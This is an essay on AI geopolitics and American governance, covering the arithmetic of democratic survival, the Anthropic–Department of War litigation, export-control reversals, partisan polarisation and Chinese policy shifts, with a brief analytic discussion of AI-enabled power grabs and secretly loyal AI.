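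Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese government with decisive AI would have a 95% chance of remaining unaccountable, and an American one a 40% chance of becoming so. Accountable government would then have a 60% chance under an American lead and a 5% chance under a Chinese one. If the American risk were 80%, the 60% would fall to 20%. The argument of *The Manhattan Trap* therefore reduces the difference between the two outcomes, but eliminates it only if American restraints would do no good at all. The reduction still matters, because a smaller difference would justify taking fewer risks to be first.

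An elected American leader might be able to use AI to stay in power even if the United States had no lead over China, because AI too weak to overcome Chinese nuclear weapons might still be strong enough to control Americans. This danger therefore depends less on which country gets powerful AI first than on how Americans govern the AI they have.

### The arithmetic of permanence

Even reliable institutions may fail if they have to survive for long enough. Suppose that accountable government has a 99% chance of surviving each period, and that once people lose it they never get it back. The chance that it survives two periods is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. After 69 periods the chance is about half, and after 100 it is 37%. After 459 periods it falls below 1% for the first time:

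0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0099

This takes until about 2485 if a period is a year, and 1,836 years if it is a four-year presidential term. The 1% is an assumption, and we can't use history to confirm it. The United States has held 60 presidential elections on schedule. A country with a 1% risk of failure per term would have a 55% chance of getting through 60 terms, and one with a 3% risk would have a 16% chance, so the American record is compatible with either.

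The conclusion depends more on the assumption that failure is permanent, which so far has often been false. Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in India in 1975 and jailed her opponents, but she held an election in 1977 and lost it. Hungarian voters removed Orbán after sixteen years. If a failed democracy has a 5% chance of recovering in each period, and a working one has a 1% chance of failing, the country will be democratic 83% of the time in the long run, or 5/(1 + 5).

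Recovery helps much less if even a few failures are permanent. Suppose the risk of failure is 1% per period, and people immediately repair nine failures in ten, but in the tenth case a ruler uses AI to make recovery impossible. The risk of permanent failure is then 0.1% per period. Accountable government has a 63% chance of lasting 459 periods, but its chance of survival falls below 1% after about 4,600.

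The result also changes if the risk falls over time. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% of its current value each period, the risks add up to no more than about 50%, however long the future is, and the chance of never failing is about 61%. A slower decline might not prevent eventual failure, because very small risks can still add up without limit.

| Assumption | Chance of accountable government after 100 periods | After 459 periods | In the very long run |
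|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, no recovery | 37% | Just under 1% | 0% |
| 1% risk, 5% chance of recovery per period | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 1% risk, one failure in ten permanent and the others repaired at once | 90% | 63% | 0% |
| Risk starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% per period, no recovery | 65% | 61% | 61% |

By the same arithmetic, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling in each period would almost certainly fall within 459 periods. AI could make its rule permanent only by reducing that chance to nearly zero, for example by making revolt impossible and settling every succession.

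If the first row of the table described the United States, an American lead would delay permanent dictatorship by 100 periods on average, but not prevent it. The delay would matter a great deal to the people living then, and they could use the time to reduce the risk. For the very long run, the health of American democracy when powerful AI arrives matters less than whether Americans could still recover from a failure and whether they would make the next one less likely.

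### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, is the most direct test so far of whether anyone can limit the American government's use of AI. Both sides agree on most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

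American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans when they wrote existing laws.

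The government argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. There is a serious democratic argument for this, since voters chose the president and can punish his party but cannot remove the head of Anthropic. A department official also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. But a promise to use AI only lawfully gives little protection where the law is out of date. Government agencies can already buy large amounts of personal data from brokers without a warrant, and AI makes that data far more revealing.

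On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflicted, since using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

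Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the changeover. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally excluded Anthropic under two laws. The next day one of his under-secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

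Anthropic challenged the two exclusions in separate courts, and the courts disagreed. Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond before punishing it. She also held that Hegseth had no power to order the wider boycott. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage military systems, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

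In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other exclusion. The judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever the motive. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not to punish it for its opinions.

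Lin had accepted evidence that Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, and couldn't change or shut down a model it had already delivered. The appeals court worried about what the company might do earlier, during training. Both can be right, because a company with no access to a delivered model can still train the next one to refuse. The majority relied partly on a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This was probably the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also described. The researchers were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

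Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She said a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

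In late November 2026 the department's exclusion was still in force, so defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department. Lin's permanent injunction still blocked the wider measures. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were working with Anthropic. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which belongs to the same department, had begun using the company's Mythos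 model in April.

The dispute shows that an American company can refuse the president in public, sue his government and stop the worst of the punishment within about a month. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and employees of its competitors submitted arguments supporting it. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company challenging its government this way.

The cases were about how the government could treat a supplier that objected, and neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The department didn't need Anthropic's consent if another company would agree, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of Trump's order. Even if Anthropic had won completely, its restrictions would have been promises in a contract, and the company had no way to see whether the department kept them.

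The appeals court's ruling also makes it riskier for companies to build AI that refuses orders. An AI that refused only unlawful orders would in principle comply with a contract for all lawful uses, but officials and the AI might disagree about what was lawful. A department that fears refusal can now treat how a supplier trains its AI as a security risk. That could discourage companies from training AI to refuse unlawful orders, which is the best available substitute for a soldier's willingness to refuse them.

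### Company heads and nationalisation

The head of an AI company could also become too powerful to restrain. Amodei compares this danger to that of the East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India with an army about twice the size of Britain's. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have complete control of AI, and that both need checks on their power. He runs an AI company, so this conclusion goes against his own interest, though it also supports his argument against leaving everything to the government.

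The checks inside companies are weaker than those inside a democracy. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of the shareholder votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't remove him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which got him reinstated within five days. Employees who can refuse to work thus don't always restrain their leader. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, can choose a majority of the company's directors. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

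A company head who wanted to rule a country would face a government with soldiers, police and the power to cut off his electricity. He would probably need allies in the government, or AI inside it that was secretly loyal to him. The East India Company depended on the British government for its charter, which let successive governments bring it under control in stages and take over its territories in 1858. An AI company depends on the American state in much the same way, at least until it has military power of its own.

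*Nationalisation*, in which the state takes ownership or full control of the companies' AI, would remove much of the danger from company heads. It might also protect the models better from theft and let voters replace the people who make decisions about them. But it would give control of the strongest AI to the president, who already commands the armed forces, and no company could then refuse him as Anthropic did. If he could use the AI to stay in power regardless of how people voted, having an elected official in charge would no longer be an advantage.

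Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was a step in this direction, though carrying it out would have left Anthropic in private hands. The 1950 Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first. It is unclear whether he could use it to make a company supply AI without the company's usual restrictions. A president probably couldn't nationalise AI companies by decree. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Congress could grant a president that power by law, and in an emergency it might do so quickly.

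### Amodei's proposed safeguards

In June 2026, while Anthropic's lawsuits were under way, Amodei proposed four legal safeguards against a government that might use AI to escape the limits on its power. Three of them concern autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two uses his company had refused to allow.

He would require fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Judges or a legal review panel might have an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority. This would block a leader who ordered an army of drones to keep him in power. An off switch could also make judges stronger, because they now rely on the executive branch to enforce their orders against itself, and a switch could work without its help. The armed forces would have a good reason to object, since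 an enemy who obtained the switch could disable their weapons in a war.

Amodei also wants to ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, including by the police. A government that wanted to fire on protesters would then still need people to do it. An 1878 law generally forbids the army from acting as police, but the Insurrection Act lets the president use the army against unrest. A ban on autonomous weapons with a similar exception might fail when Americans most needed it. Even without an exception, the government could comply by having one person approve the decisions of hundreds of drones.

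Another proposal would stop the government from buying Americans' data from private companies and analysing it in bulk. This would block the easiest legal route to mass surveillance, but it would not affect the tax, benefit and immigration records the government already holds, which AI could combine into detailed profiles.

The last proposal would give people and organisations facing government action, such as a prosecution or regulatory case, the right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This would stop the government from overwhelming its critics with cases they couldn't afford to fight. It would have helped some of the people who struggled to find a law firm willing to oppose Trump. It wouldn't help someone who didn't know the government was watching them, and security agencies would resist giving defendants AI as good as their own secret models.

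Amodei proposed more separation of power within AI companies, independent testing of the strongest models, and a government power to block dangerous ones. He recognised that officials could abuse that power, and asked for protection against political favouritism. His own company's experience shows why this protection is necessary. An administration that can call a supplier a security risk after a contract dispute might also find a safety reason to block its next model.

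Amodei's four safeguards against government abuse would do little about hidden loyalties. To guard against those, Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to audit their systems, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one person could secretly control all of it. They also want developers to share their strongest AI with several parties, which would reduce the danger of exclusive access. But having several suppliers also allows a government to replace any company that refuses an order. A legal limit that applied to every supplier would solve this problem, but Congress would have to pass it, probably over a president's objections, and later Congresses would have to keep it.

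## Whether American policy can hold a course

A healthy democracy can still change its policies every few years. If voters replace a president who wants to regulate AI companies with one who doesn't, nobody has broken the rules, even if the new policy is foolish. British democracy was secure while governments nationalised the steel industry in 1951, began selling it back to private owners in 1953 and nationalised it again in 1967. Democratic backsliding is a separate problem, because it weakens the restraints on whoever holds office.

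Frequent policy reversals would weaken the case for an American lead in AI even if American institutions were sound. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead of China in 2028. Whoever is president from January 2029 would inherit that lead, and could let it shrink by selling China better chips or use it in ways the previous president had promised not to. Anyone who supports an American lead because of one administration's plans is therefore also relying on the next administration to keep to them.

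Reversals also make it harder to bargain with other countries. Amodei's entente would reward authoritarian countries for turning to liberal democracy. The transition would take many years, so their leaders would have to believe that several American presidents in a row would honour the offer. To use invented numbers, if each new administration had a 70% chance of keeping an earlier promise, the promise would have a 34% chance of lasting through three changes of administration (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A sensible foreign leader would discount such a promise heavily. If each administration had a 90% chance of keeping it, the overall chance would be 73%.

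Foreign leaders have good reason to make this calculation. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying, but Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. The Senate had not approved either agreement as a treaty, which made it easier for the next president to leave.

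### From Biden's order to the White House accord

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies that trained very large AI models to tell the government about their work and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Transformer reported that David Sacks later cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Both administrations said they wanted to stay ahead of China, but they drew opposite conclusions about regulation.

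The revocation ended the requirement under Biden's order that companies report to the government, but it left his AI Safety Institute in place. The institute became CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name, and still tests American and Chinese models.

Trump's position on AI changed during September 2026. He had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and in mid-September he rejected any guardrail except a strong president. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking into others. Amodei signed for Anthropic four days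 after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of his company.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), but it appears to have no legal force. On the day of the signing, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Five days later, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the published documents giving the force a role in enforcing the accord.

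The accord is a smaller reversal than it looks, because Trump still opposed federal regulation after signing it. It is also easier to abandon than Biden's order, which a president had to revoke, because any of the six companies can ignore the accord without breaking the law.

### Selling chips to China

Export controls are the part of American policy that most directly affects the length of the lead, and they have changed often.

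| Policy | Began | Ended | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months, without ever taking effect |
| Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months |
| Ban on selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 | October 2022 | December 2025 | A little over 3 years |

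The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, let close allies buy American AI chips freely, let most other countries buy them up to a limit, and barred China and other rivals from buying them. Two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it did not replace it for eighteen months. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares this to throwing out a toaster before buying a new one.

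Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to be just weak enough for sale in China under Biden's controls. The Trump administration stopped those sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is several times as powerful. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that the Commerce Department set in January 2026. US laboratories had to test the chips, and sales to China could not exceed half of the number sold to American customers.

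Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips for sale to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the figures in November. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four as companies linked to China's armed forces, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

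Far fewer chips reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reported that none had arrived by May and very few by July. In the three months to late October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's family. But around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, had not let them in. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China.

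Trump's decision therefore narrowed the gap in computing power less than the approvals suggest, but little of that was due to American policy. If Beijing had wanted the chips, China could have received hundreds of thousands of them within a year.

The day before Nvidia's announcement, Commerce had moved in the opposite direction. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia. A new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Commerce had thus approved selling Tencent 200 times as many chips as a Malaysian data centre may now offer it without a licence. Both transactions require a licence, so the policies don't strictly contradict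 each other, but they make little sense together because the government can't monitor chips in China more easily than in Malaysia.

The rule also changed how Commerce reads its own regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce had earlier advised that those regulations did not cover selling computing power as a service. Commerce now says its 2023 rule had already prohibited such sales to Chinese companies, so firms that relied on the earlier advice may have been breaking the law for three years. The announcement from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the administration was divided.

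Elections explain only some of these changes. Trump revoked Biden's order and dropped the diffusion rule soon after taking office, but he imposed and lifted the halt on H20 sales himself. He also kept Biden's limit on chips like the H200 for most of a year, then removed it after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia.

Policy that depends so much on one president's friendships can change at any time. Congress has left most decisions about chips to the executive branch and seldom restrains the president, so he can reverse his own policies as easily as his predecessor's.

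Congress may now take back some of that power. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills on chips to the annual defence package. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling China its Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The others would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and require a way to track chips sent abroad. The defence package has passed every year for half a century, and a later president could not simply cancel a ban written into law. But a ban that began in December 2026 and lasted only 18 months would end in June 2028, the year Anthropic expects powerful AI to exist.

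### Federal and state rules

The federal government has also changed its position on whether states may regulate AI. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump tried to get a similar result by executive order. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered "onerous".

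A president can't repeal a state law by order, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center has repeatedly argued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may still have had an effect. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one that drops many safety and testing requirements.

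In Congress, the leading bill has moved the other way. The draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented in June would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By 19 November Trahan had rewritten the outline so that states could keep any law stricter than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the change. Blair Levin, a former official at the Federal Communications Commission, expects deadlock because he thinks a Democratic House won't pass broad pre-emption of state laws and Trump won't sign a bill without it, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026).

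### Partisan hostility

If Americans increasingly dislike the other party, each new president has more reason to undo what the last one did. Researchers usually measure this dislike, called affective polarisation, by asking people to rate both parties on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that in 1978 the average American partisan rated their own party 27 points above the other. By 2020 the gap was 56 points, and it had grown faster than in any of the other eleven wealthy democracies they studied.

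Hostility could also make voters excuse a leader of their own party who breaks democratic rules. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested this in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They asked about 1,700 Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates who differed in party, policies and personal background. Some candidates also supported an undemocratic measure, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party or ignoring court rulings by judges from that party.

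Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12% of their votes on average. But many of the voters who turned against them had an acceptable alternative, often from their own party. Graham and Svolik estimated that only about 3.5% of voters would abandon a candidate they otherwise preferred in order to defend democracy. If that share of a candidate's supporters switched sides, a 52% to 48% win would shrink to 50.2% to 49.8%. Few American districts are that close. Strong partisans were the least willing to switch.

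A real election gave a similar result. The day before a 2017 election for Montana's House seat, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by mail, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast after the news broke. Gianforte lost support mainly in politically moderate places, and he still won the seat.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether partisan hostility itself causes support for undemocratic practices. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood (2023) changed how warmly people felt towards the other party, and found no detectable effect on their support for democratic rules. In a study of more than 32,000 Americans, Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tried 25 ways of reducing partisan conflict. Almost all of them reduced hostility, but far fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices. A more promising cause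 is misperception of the other side. Alia Braley and colleagues (2023) found that partisans greatly overestimated how willing their opponents were to break democratic rules, and became less willing to break them themselves when they learned the truth.

The Montana case concerns a single election, and the other experiments measure answers to questions or choices between imaginary candidates. Together they give good reason to doubt that voters will reliably punish their own party for abusing AI. They provide less evidence about whether the next president will cancel the current one's AI policy, which depends on whether AI itself becomes a partisan issue.

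AI had not become a partisan issue by the end of 2026, at least not in the way that abortion or immigration has. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, though Republicans had more trust in the United States to regulate it well. In an exit poll at the 2026 midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres.

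Congress has been less divided over chips than the administration has. Although Trump had just begun to allow H200 sales, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act in January by 42 votes to 2 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The disagreements that have changed policy most have been between Republicans who want to contain China and Republicans who want the world to buy American chips. A Democratic president might therefore change export controls less than the next argument inside a Republican White House would.

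### AI companies' money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the 2026 elections mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched in August 2025, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry. Meta set up two more super PACs, one for California and one for state elections elsewhere. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safety rules for AI.

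The model was the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs spent about $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic. The following year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted.

The AI companies got less for their money. Many of the Democrats who take over Congress in January have promised investigations of AI companies, Nvidia's chip sales and the industry's links with the White House. We can't tell how the candidates would have done without the spending, because many other things affected the results. But super PACs probably work best when voters aren't paying attention to an issue, as with cryptocurrency in 2024, and most voters in 2026 cared about AI.

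Lobbying on technical details has been more effective. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to remove a bill from the defence package that would have given American buyers priority for its chips. The bill's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. That is about a twentieth of what Leading the Future raised. A year later Nvidia's scandal made it hard for Congress to do the company another favour. Company influence can therefore make policy less stable, because a firm may win a lot while its leaders are in favour and quickly lose it when they no longer are.

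### What has stayed the same

In its paper on 2028, Anthropic credits much of the American lead in computing to the policies of the last three administrations. Despite the changes since 2022, no president has allowed Nvidia to sell its best chips to China, and Trump has repeatedly opposed selling Blackwells there. The controls on chipmaking machines go back further, to 2019, when Trump's first administration persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from sending China its most advanced machines. Biden kept up the pressure. Without those machines, Chinese factories have struggled to make enough advanced chips.

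So the reversals have affected China's access to second-best chips, while the most important restrictions have lasted through two changes of president. This is strong evidence that Americans can sustain at least some policies. But second-best chips keep getting better, and if China could buy last year's chips in bulk, it might need only slightly more time to train powerful AI.

The United States has held a course for much longer in the past. From 1947 to 1991 nine presidents tried to contain the Soviet Union, although the White House changed parties five times. They disagreed about Vietnam, arms control and much else, but both parties generally saw the Soviet Union as the main threat, and the NATO treaty committed the country to defend its allies. Both parties now see China as the main rival. But they have no comparable agreement about what the United States would do with powerful AI, and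 such an agreement would do more than shared hostility to China to help other countries trust an American lead.

States have filled some of the gaps that Washington left. A California law from 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which replaces some of the duties that ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, defends such experiments and objected to three years of federal pre-emption because that is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He withdrew his own bill earlier in 2026 but plans to bring it back. State laws can make a company's behaviour more predictable from one president to the next, but states can't control exports, negotiate with China or decide how the armed forces use AI.

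Democracies also correct mistakes by reversing policy, and this ability is central to Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead. If hurrying towards powerful AI is a mistake, or if a president begins to use it against his opponents, a country that never changed its policy would be more dangerous than one that did. Advocates of an American lead therefore can't value steadiness and the ability to change equally in every case.

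A country can hold a course and still adapt if it makes some commitments harder to reverse than others. A limit on domestic surveillance or a promise to a rival needs to last, so it belongs in a law or a treaty. The details of a safety test should change whenever someone finds a better test. Since 2023 the United States has made nearly all its AI policy through executive orders, agency rules and voluntary agreements, so its promises have been about as easy to change as its technical details.

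### Reversals in China

One-party rule hasn't kept Chinese policy steady either. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group's sale of shares, beginning a campaign that reached most of China's technology industry. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, regulators ordered its app out of Chinese app stores. Later that month the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, and the largest tutoring company, New Oriental, dismissed 60,000 people. By October 2022 Alibaba's shares had lost about four-fifths of their value.

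The government had already begun to change its policy. In March 2022, with the economy slowing, a senior official promised to finish the campaign soon and support the companies' share prices. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma, whose criticism of regulators had preceded the campaign, to a televised meeting with business leaders. Investors in 2019, whether foreign or Chinese, could not vote on any of these changes and had no election date to help them anticipate when policy might shift.

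China abandoned zero-COVID even more suddenly. In October 2022 Xi defended the policy at the party congress. On 7 December, after the protests and as infections spread, the government ended most of it. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster, and hospitals had little time to prepare. Officials reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle later estimated 1.87 million extra deaths among people over 30 in two months. Democracies also handled the pandemic badly in many ways. But if Chinese officials had been able to argue openly for an exit during 2022, the government might have vaccinated more old people first.

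Long-term planning has worked much better when the goal was to build an industry. China opened its first 350-kilometre-an-hour railway line in 2008, and by the end of 2024 it had about 48,000 kilometres of high-speed railway, more than the rest of the world combined. It began subsidising electric cars in 2009 and made about 70% of the world's supply in 2024. American support for electric cars over the same period rose and fell with the party in power, and in 2025 Congress ended the main tax credit for buyers.

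China's record on chips shows the limits of planning. In 2014 it created a large state fund to build up its chip industry, and in 2015 it set a target of making 70% of the chips it used by 2025. It missed the target by a wide margin, partly because of export controls. But it kept trying, and its refusal to accept most of the H200s in 2026 fits that effort, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. On AI itself, China's March 2026 plan proposes only to "explore development paths" towards general AI, as Transformer noted. China has therefore steadily pursued wide adoption of AI but has not yet committed itself to a race for powerful AI.

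Steady goals don't make China's promises reliable. China agreed in a 1984 treaty with Britain that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms for fifty years after the 1997 handover. In 2020 Beijing imposed a security law, which police have since used to arrest many of the city's opposition politicians. China denies breaking the treaty, but no Chinese court or legislature could have blocked the law. An American president who breaks a promise may at least face lawsuits, hearings and a successor who wants to restore it.

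American policy is most likely to change direction next in January 2029, and other governments can prepare for that. Nobody outside the Communist Party's leadership knows when Chinese policy will next change. Xi is 73, and his successor could keep his policies for twenty years or abandon the most important ones within a few years, as Deng did after Mao's death.

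## What people in other countries should prefer

Nearly four in five people live in neither the United States nor China. They can't vote in American elections, and few of them will ever deal with the Chinese police, so the difference between the two political systems may matter less to them than it seems. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, judges countries by whether they are aggressive rather than authoritarian, and finds the United States far more dangerous than China. Its examples include the wars that followed the 11 September 2001 attacks, the killing of alleged drug smugglers in the Caribbean, the capture of Venezuela's president and the threat to seize Greenland.

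Advocates of an American lead can reply that a ruler who answers to nobody at home can start a war more easily. They can also argue that if a lead in AI became a decisive advantage, the country that held it would in effect rule foreigners too. Those foreigners would then need limits on its power as much as its own citizens do, but would have no vote.

### Whether democracies are more peaceful

Democracies have hardly ever fought wars against each other, a pattern that political scientists call the *democratic peace*. The usual explanations are that voters dislike paying and dying for wars, elected politicians are used to bargaining, and democracies trade a lot with each other. In 1995 Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa offered a less comforting explanation, that democracies were at peace because they shared an enemy. They found that the pattern was clear only after 1945, when most democracies opposed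 the Soviet Union. The peace has outlasted the Soviet Union by 35 years, which is evidence against their explanation, although an American president has threatened to take territory from Denmark in that time.

Even if democracies tend not to fight each other, as the democratic peace theory holds, this protects only people who live in democracies. Most studies find that democracies go to war about as often as other countries, because they still fight dictatorships. By V-Dem's classification, about seven in ten people live in autocracies, so the research gives most people in other countries little reassurance.

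Some dictatorships are also more warlike than others. Jessica Weeks found in 2012 that civilian dictatorships in which senior party members can restrain the leader start conflicts about as rarely as democracies do, while personal dictators and military rulers start more. China was closer to this restrained type before Xi Jinping removed many of the limits on his power. Weeks' finding is a reason to worry about how he or a successor would use AI abroad, though China has not fought a war since he took over.

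Voters can restrain a war only if they know what their country is losing. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed border. China kept its soldiers' deaths secret for eight months, then jailed a blogger who questioned the official number. American presidents find it much harder to hide deaths, and the war in Iran was one reason Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. But that vote came eight months after the war began. AI could weaken this restraint further, because a war fought by drones might kill very few Americans.

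### Wars, coups and dictators

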